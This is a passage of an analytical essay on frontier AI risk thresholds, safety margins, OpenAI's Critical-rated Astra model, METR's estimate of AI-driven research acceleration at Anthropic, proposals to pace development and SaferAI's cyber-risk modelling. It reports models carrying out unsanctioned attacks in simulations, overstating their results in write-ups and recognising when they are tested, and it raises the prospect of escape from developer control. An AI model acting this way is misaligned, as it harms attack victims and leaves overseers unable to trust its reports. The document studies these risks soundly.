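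If growth doubles to 6 points a month, the same model reaches almost 63 by the next test, and the developer learns of the danger after it has begun. Monthly testing is not quite enough, because the margin becomes 6 × (1 + 2) + 5, or 23 points. The developer also has to lower the alert to 37 or respond faster.

If a new training method adds 25 points at once, on top of steady growth of 3 points a month, a model that scored just under 40 can reach about 70 without setting off an alert. Weekly tests wouldn't help, because a sudden gain falls between two tests however close together they are. The developer would need a wider margin instead. Leaving room for both the jump and the steady growth would mean setting the alert at 15, where it would go off for many harmless models.

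The developer also doesn't know how large the next jump could be. If each new model has a 5% chance of a jump bigger than the margin, the chance of at least one such jump over ten models is 40%. How much a wider margin helps depends on how quickly larger jumps become less likely. If the sizes of jumps follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, doubling the margin only cuts the 5% to about 1.8%, and the chance over ten models is still 16%.

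### The first model to reach Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its framework. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of new results. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

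The improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was large. The figures come from the OpenAI system card, and the last two rows are from tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

| Hacking test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Software modelled on internal systems | 1 of 22 targets | 10 of 22 targets |
| Flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 challenges | 86 of 226 challenges |
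| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |

The same change of model raised scores on the three biology tests described earlier by between 0 and 0.10. A single figure for "progress per model" would have been badly wrong for either biology or hacking. A developer needs a separate margin for each kind of ability, because past gains in one kind are a poor guide to gains in another.

Even with these results, OpenAI had to use judgement to reach its verdict, because the definition mentions "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts, who were not allowed to give the model hints, watched it break out of a widely used browser. The first breakout took 29 hours, on a build that turned out to lack some protections, and the model needed 12 more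 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. One browser and one operating system are arguably not "many", so OpenAI seems to have read its threshold cautiously.

OpenAI's response was less orderly than its framework implied. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. A commentary from that year, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described changes to the framework as forthcoming. In the meantime, the company paused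 the Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules and continued the rest. It held back a large training run until 28 August.

The threshold delayed a flagship model and led OpenAI to add monitoring that it estimates takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Thresholds are meant mainly to make developers decide in advance what counts as adequate, but OpenAI decided this in under four weeks, with the model already built and awaiting launch.

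The evidence that the safeguards were adequate is also hard to combine. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests written to get past its refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the attack on Hugging Face, Sol targeted the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Yet in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in 32% of runs. After the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Filters and monitors add protection beyond the model's own behaviour, so neither the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse nor the 32% of runs with attacks is the rate at which harm would get through. OpenAI doesn't publish an estimate of that rate, and the framework doesn't require one.

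### Does ability grow gradually?

Safety margins depend on an assumption that Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) state openly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They call it approximate continuity, meaning that they do not expect large jumps in general ability relative to the computing power and research effort that go in. If they are right, flaws in a safety method should show up in somewhat weaker systems first, while there is time to fix them. But they allow that AI systems could speed up research, in which case the inputs, and with them ability, could grow very fast from month to month. A developer that tests every three months would then run out of margin even without a jump in ability relative to inputs.

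"General ability" is also an average over many skills, while thresholds are about particular ones. Even if every component skill improves smoothly, success at a long task can appear to jump. With 80% reliability per step, a model finishes a 20-step attack about 1% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 98%, 67%. This is more a reason to score the individual steps than to stop worrying, because their reliability gives earlier warning. Some people are reassured that the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, but an attacker does need to complete the whole chain. OpenAI's ExploitBench gives credit for each of 16 stages on the way to a working attack, while its ExploitGym gives none for partial progress.

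Chance in training can also produce a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of the same small models, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models had to handle longer sequences than those they were trained on. At some model sizes, the results fell into two clusters because some runs learned the skill and others didn't. The share of successful runs changed smoothly with model size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see either a steady trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seeds.

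That matters because a developer usually trains its largest model only once. Suppose 20% of runs at the present scale would produce some dangerous skill, and 40% at the next. The developer then has an 80% chance of seeing no sign of the skill now. If the skill appears in the next model, it will look like a leap, although the underlying chance only doubled. An early-warning test of the present model covers only the one run the developer happened to get. Zhao and colleagues worked mostly with small models and artificial tasks, so we don't know how often this happens with hacking or biology skills in the largest models. One way to find out would be to do smaller trial runs with several random seeds.

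The scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out unfamiliar interactive environments, are the most dramatic recent case. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup. Several models were released between these results, so they don't show how big the largest single step was. They also don't contradict Shah and colleagues, since spending on computing and research grew over the same months. But someone who set an alert at 20% in March and waited eight months to test again would not have learned that scores had passed it until they reached 70%.

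The same model scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. This 30-point difference involved no new training and belongs in the "test error" part of the margin, for which I allowed 5 points in the invented example.

 The steady-growth calculation therefore needs a much larger allowance for error than 5 points whenever a better setup could unlock that much.

### Numerical limits at xAI

A developer can also set limits on how often a model misbehaves. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) promised quantitative thresholds for both malicious use and loss of control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post, quotes two of them. One required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and the other required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. In June 2026, xAI published a newer *Frontier Artificial Intelligence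 Framework*, which sorts behaviour into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities, so the 2025 figures are best read as an example of the method.

The thresholds are not a strong example. If each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who makes 14 independent attempts has about an even chance of getting at least one. The post calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" because meeting them is little evidence of safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that xAI's framework covered few risks and didn't specify what would happen if a model exceeded a limit. A numerical threshold is useful only if it measures something close to the harm and leads to a decision.

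### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, including four that everyone must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also have to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They may not go ahead with a model until its risks are acceptable.

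The code also requires a safety margin, which must allow for gains in ability after the assessment, abilities that tests fail to bring out, and safeguards that people or models get around. Google DeepMind lists several of the same uncertainties among the factors it may consider. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, has risk tiers for exactly the four compulsory risks.

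The requirements still leave developers a lot of discretion. Estimates may be qualitative, so a developer can comply by rating a probability "unlikely" and an impact "high". Developers may base tiers on capabilities alone. The margin must be "appropriate", but the requirements give no method for working out its size. A developer that assumes steady growth will find a much smaller margin appropriate than one that expects jumps.

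California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess their capability thresholds.

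California's law sets a far lower bar for catastrophic harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the law's definition but fall well short of the framework's "thousands", and OpenAI's threshold for financial damage is at least a hundred times higher. But the law gives no figure for probability. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of one in ten or one in 10,000, and each developer decides where to put the threshold.

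### The case for putting numbers on the tiers

In *Risk Tiers* (2025), Caputo, Campos and colleagues propose that developers, where they can, define tiers by expected harm, expressed as an X% chance of Y deaths or Y dollars of damage, as the aviation and nuclear power industries do. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first or a 5% chance of the second might not be.

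One advantage is that such a tier depends on who can use a model and what safeguards it has, which a capability test doesn't measure. A model that can find flaws in hardened software has the same ability whether 100 vetted defenders use it or 100 million strangers do, but the expected harm is very different. A safeguard that stops nine attacks in ten doesn't change the capability score either, but it cuts the expected harm from those attacks by up to 90%. With figures for each, a developer could compare restricting access with adding a safeguard. Governments could add up the risk from several companies, which they can't do with "High" at one company and a "Critical Capability Level" at another. Somebody would also have to state openly how much risk the public is being asked to accept. Caputo and colleagues note that this is a political question which, without regulation, the companies currently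 answer for themselves.

The developers have reasons for their reluctance. Capability tests are comparatively simple to run and don't require uncertain estimates of how likely an attack is and how bad it would be. Google DeepMind says the science of risk assessment is still developing. OpenAI notes that some of the harms it wants to prevent have never happened, so their rate can't be estimated from past deployments. A published figure might also seem far more reliable than it is. Caputo and colleagues accept some of these reasons. They think the possible outcomes of loss of control vary too much for a useful estimate of severity at present, and they recommend using carefully chosen scenarios for risks whose error bars are too wide.

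When OpenAI's leaders decided that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, they must have had some estimate of the remaining risk, even if nobody wrote it down. Publishing even a wide range, such as between one in 1,000 and one in 20, would have let outsiders see what they disagreed with. The Future of Life Institute credits only Meta, among the companies it reviewed, with thresholds based on outcomes, though it considers Meta's trigger for action too high. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in only 8 of 12 companies' policies.

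Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is the best place to start using numbers, because organisations already record attacks and because AI will probably exploit easy flaws in weak systems before hard ones in strong systems. Small incidents would then provide data before large ones occurred. This reasoning also assumes gradual progress. OpenAI's models went from their first High rating in cybersecurity to a possible Critical rating between February and August 2026, which left about six months to collect the data.

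## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research, and proposals to slow it

A safety margin has to cover the growth in a model's ability between one test and the next. That growth may speed up if AI models do more of the research that produces their successors. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, a model designs and builds its own successor with little human help. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, notes that some economic models predict automated research would compress many years of progress into months. Others predict a much smaller speedup. The predictions vary partly because feedback magnifies the effect of small differences in assumptions.

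### Why feedback widens the range of outcomes

An invented example shows the mechanism. Let A be the level of AI ability, on a scale where it starts at 1, and suppose it grows according to

dA/dt = A^(1+k)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is A^k. If k is zero, ability grows by the same percentage in every period. If k is positive, better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it, so the growth rate rises. If k is negative, the growing difficulty outweighs the help from AI, and the growth rate falls. For any k other than zero, the solution is A = (1 − kt)^(−1/k).

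| k | A after 1 time unit | A after 2 | A after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 13 | 98 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 21 | 2,150 |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. After one time unit, the highest value is only about a third above the lowest, so someone with a noisy measure of ability could hardly tell the four cases apart. After three units, the highest is about 200 times the lowest. If the four values of k are equally likely, the expected value of A is then about 570, and 94% of that comes from k = 0.3.

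If k is one third, A becomes infinite after exactly three time units. Real research would run short of chips, electricity or ideas long before that, but the equation still describes how uncertainty behaves as A grows. Suppose the analyst's beliefs about k spread smoothly up to one third. The chance that A exceeds a large number x then falls roughly as x^(−1/3), so a result a thousand times larger is only about ten times less likely. This is a power law with an exponent below 1, so its average is infinite. Modest uncertainty about k is therefore enough to produce a fat tail, as uncertainty about the spread of a bell curve did in Weitzman's analysis.

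### A threshold at twice the old speed

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is based on the speed of progress and has two conditions, as summarised by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

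In August 2026 Anthropic decided that it had not met the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is, it was noticeably less confident in that rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish a good model from a better one.

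Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its August report than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

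### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic measures the speed of research only indirectly. At each release, the company gives the new model the same optimisation task and records the speed-up it achieves. Winsome Marketing reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview a 52-fold one by April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to achieve about a fourfold speed-up. Once a model achieves 13 times the speed-up of a skilled person, an even higher score does little to show whether it can decide which experiments are worth running.

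Outside evaluators have the same trouble. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but didn't have enough hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged, partly on other evidence, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

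Code is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations notes in a commentary that a typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. By the third quarter, output per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's account of Anthropic's October securities filing. That is more than a fivefold increase in one quarter, and research almost certainly did not speed up that much. More code also needs more checking, and Winsome Marketing reports that human code review became the new bottleneck. Anthropic responded, it says, with an automated reviewer that catches about a third of bugs before the code goes into use.

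Staff surveys address the question more directly, but people are poor judges of their own speed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey as evidence that its models couldn't automate research. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its earlier work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more serious objection was to the underlying argument, because Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research but overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed it up first.

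By October, Anthropic's staff were giving much larger estimates. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about 12-fold. According to Brinsa, METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa adds that an experiment someone can now set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

Anthropic's newest measure is the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, so they may share a bias in favour of work like their own.

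Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work wouldn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real figure could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower because checking Claude's work takes time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of a trend only a few months long, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

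### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

METR had far better access than any earlier outside reviewer of the question. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

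In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic adapted it from an index by the research group Epoch AI.

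| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so an interval that also covered this uncertainty would have to include 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration.

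METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so the estimate includes models that were never released. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

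METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on this.

#### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

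If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the speed to about 1.8 times the old rate. The choice of baseline matters as much as AI's share of the increase. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If that rate was 20% above METR's average, an estimate of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. METR warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

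The central estimate is near two and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so the chance that Anthropic has crossed the line is about one half. In its review of the August report, METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed what it calls an early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed it.

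A warning that depends on telling a speedup of 1.9 from one of 2.1 is of little use, because nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely until long after the fact. This uncertainty is a reason to act as though Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Adding extra safeguards a few months early would take some time and money, but a few months' delay could matter a great deal if growth is compounding.

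#### Evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR quotes the company as saying it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

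The reason is fair, since publishing a method for faster research would spread the problem to other companies. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and several facts affect how much they should. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the redacted material.

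### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms have to supply the whole increase. With s as the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

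1 + 1/s

The figure is 2.5 if algorithms supplied two thirds of earlier progress, and 3 if they supplied half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If the computing power for experiments stays the same, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much labour. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

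The estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up in the Slack polls, a match Cotra finds striking. The match is weak support, though, because the calculation is very sensitive to the assumed speed-up in overall progress. The formulas give a two- to threefold labour speed-up if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, and a 16- to 25-fold one if it is three times as fast. Both inputs are within METR's plausible range, so the formulas could have matched many different poll results.

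Cotra worries more about compounding, in which better models speed up research and so produce better models sooner. A naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) within a year. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even the present pace is faster than forecasters expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

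However, METR can't determine k from one doubling of the growth rate. In the growth equation, the percentage growth rate doubles when A has risen tenfold if k is 0.3, and when it has risen 32-fold if k is 0.2. A burst of good hiring or a single new training method could also double the rate once without any feedback. To tell these cases apart, METR would need to see whether the rate keeps rising, and by then the growth may already be hard to stop.

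### What models still can't do alone

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. It gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

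In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks miss such failures because they cover only narrow tasks with easily verified answers.

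These results can be consistent with a doubling of progress because they measure something else. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could replace a researcher, while METR estimated how much faster a company makes progress when its researchers use AI. A model that can't choose a good idea can still build many experiments for someone who can. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas.

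METR's findings on autonomy also fit the more sceptical tests. It found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

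The sceptical evidence is limited too. It covers one training method and two papers, and the models Epoch AI tested were weaker than those Anthropic's staff use. It gives good reason to doubt that AI already does AI research on its own, but a poor estimate of when that might change. Epoch AI has also started on a broader measure, a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each scored from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Tracking the lowest scores could be more useful than tracking the average, since the tasks AI can't do would limit the pace of research.

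### Proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic had already made a similar case in *When AI builds itself*. According to Tom's Hardware, the company wanted the world to keep open the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic also warned that the occasional misalignment in today's models could become more common and harder to understand as those models build the next generation.

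Developers have slowed some of their own work. OpenAI held back a large training run in August after it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Anthropic decided not to release Model 2 but was not slowing its development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding a model from release doesn't slow research if staff can still use it to build the next one.

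Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law for the leading developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

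A fixed wait before each new generation of models has little effect while models take a long time to build and a large effect if build times become very short. It therefore prevents the most extreme outcomes, and nobody has to know k for it to work. Suppose the first new generation takes six months to build and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. Without a wait, a developer would complete six generations in the first 18 months and, in theory, an unlimited number within 20 months. With a three-month wait before each generation, the developer would complete only two in 18 months and never more than four in any year.

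That calculation exaggerates the delay because it assumes that all work stops during the wait. Amodei's proposal would stop only the much stronger model from helping, so people and older models could keep working. A developer might also release a series of slightly stronger models, each not "much stronger" than the last. The law would need a measure of strength that doesn't saturate, which Anthropic and METR have both struggled to find.

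#### Objections from opposite directions

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. His suspicion has some basis, because large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than new rivals can, and much of the evidence for urgency is in documents that Anthropic has redacted. But the wait would most hurt whichever company has the strongest unreleased model, and few companies seeking protection would ask for a government power to block their own training runs. Publishing more of METR's evidence would answer Sacks better than another appeal from company leaders.

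Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question how much the speed of research matters. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They urge institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

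Their argument is persuasive for effects that depend on adoption. A hospital or a court won't reorganise itself twice as fast because a laboratory's benchmark scores are rising twice as fast. The argument is less reassuring about harm that doesn't depend on institutions adopting AI, such as the agents' attack on Hugging Face or any harm done by a model that escaped from its developer.

The Council on Foreign Relations commentary criticises Anthropic for understating both the risks of the technology and the barriers to controlling it. Anthropic had written that if the world could effectively slow development, "we think that would likely be a good thing". Mowshowitz thinks progress at the extrapolated pace would probably kill everyone, and points out that governments could stop the labs or the labs could choose to stop.

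The case for a full halt doesn't depend on a particular forecast. If each new generation of models carries a 2% chance of disaster, ten generations carry about an 18% chance. Waiting longer between generations lowers that total only if people use the time to lower the 2%. Tests are saturated and models often recognise when they are being tested, so 90 days may not be enough to find out whether a model is dangerous, let alone fix it.

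Amodei opposes a general pause. A halt would also be much harder to enforce than a wait, because it would have to cover every country with a capable developer and include research on algorithms, which inspectors can't see as easily as a data centre. Limits on computing would help, because researchers need computing to test ideas, but the limits would have to be severe. In Cotra's model, a government would have to cut the computing available for experiments by a factor of ten to cancel out a tenfold speed-up in labour.

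## SaferAI's probability model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Whether slowing AI down is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm it would prevent. Few people have tried to express that harm in dollars or deaths. The most developed attempt comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate how much damage nine kinds of cyberattack would do in a year if the attackers had AI of a given ability. The European Union's code of practice requires developers to estimate risks but lets them choose the method.

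### The nuclear precedent

The approach comes from nuclear safety. Regulators once argued that reactors were safe because physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a molten core in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue that such an accident was very improbable, which required numbers. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post by SaferAI, quotes a technical adviser to the first big study, who asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

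The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the study, WASH-1400, in 1975. Its engineers used two kinds of diagram. A fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a loss of coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works.

If an accident in a fault tree requires several independent failures, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough to cause the accident and each is rare, the probability of the accident is close to the sum of their probabilities.

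Suppose a reactor loses cooling if both of its pumps fail, or if its power supply fails. Each pump fails independently one time in 100, so both fail together one time in 10,000. The power supply fails one time in 1,000. The total is about 11 in 10,000, and the power supply accounts for ten of the 11, so adding a third pump would reduce the risk only slightly.

WASH-1400 drew heavy criticism, and the Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. SaferAI argues that the study was still useful. Operators had to write down assumptions nobody had stated before, which gave critics something specific to attack. Regulators later set a numerical limit of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The study had also found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events rather than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island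 did develop from such minor events.

SaferAI tells this history to support its own project, and the comparison between nuclear reactors and AI has limits. Nuclear engineers can list a reactor's parts and most of the ways each part fails. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that there is no such list for a general-purpose AI in an open-ended setting.

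### Choosing the scenarios and setting a baseline

SaferAI first sorted attacks by attacker, target and method. This gave 560 combinations, far too many to model. Murray and colleagues dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, and favoured already common kinds of attack. They settled on nine scenarios, from fraud by a lone amateur to espionage by a leading state.

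For each scenario, they estimate

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They then split the chance of success into steps that an attacker has to complete. For each step, they ask how likely the attacker is to succeed after completing the previous step. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of completing the whole attack.

The researchers next estimate what would happen without AI, using police, industry and news reports, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. An expert then reviews the figures. To test whether reviewers would catch errors, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

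In the scenario they studied most closely, gangs of about ten people extort small companies by stealing and locking their data. The baseline assumes ten gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. Nine steps in the attack can fail. An average step succeeds about 74% of the time, but all nine succeed together only 6.4% of the time. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery rather than ransom. The annual harm is therefore

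10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

As a check, the researchers calculated that the figures imply ransom income of about $210,000 per gang member before costs, which they considered plausible.

### From test scores to attacks

SaferAI estimates what AI adds by linking a model's ability to each factor in the formula. It does this with two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench (competition puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws for which companies paid rewards). The researchers order the tasks by difficulty and ask experts to imagine an AI that can solve every task up to a certain one. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a gang with that AI would be to get through a particular step of an attack.

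Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the extortion scenario, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Each expert made 50 sets of estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of ability. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

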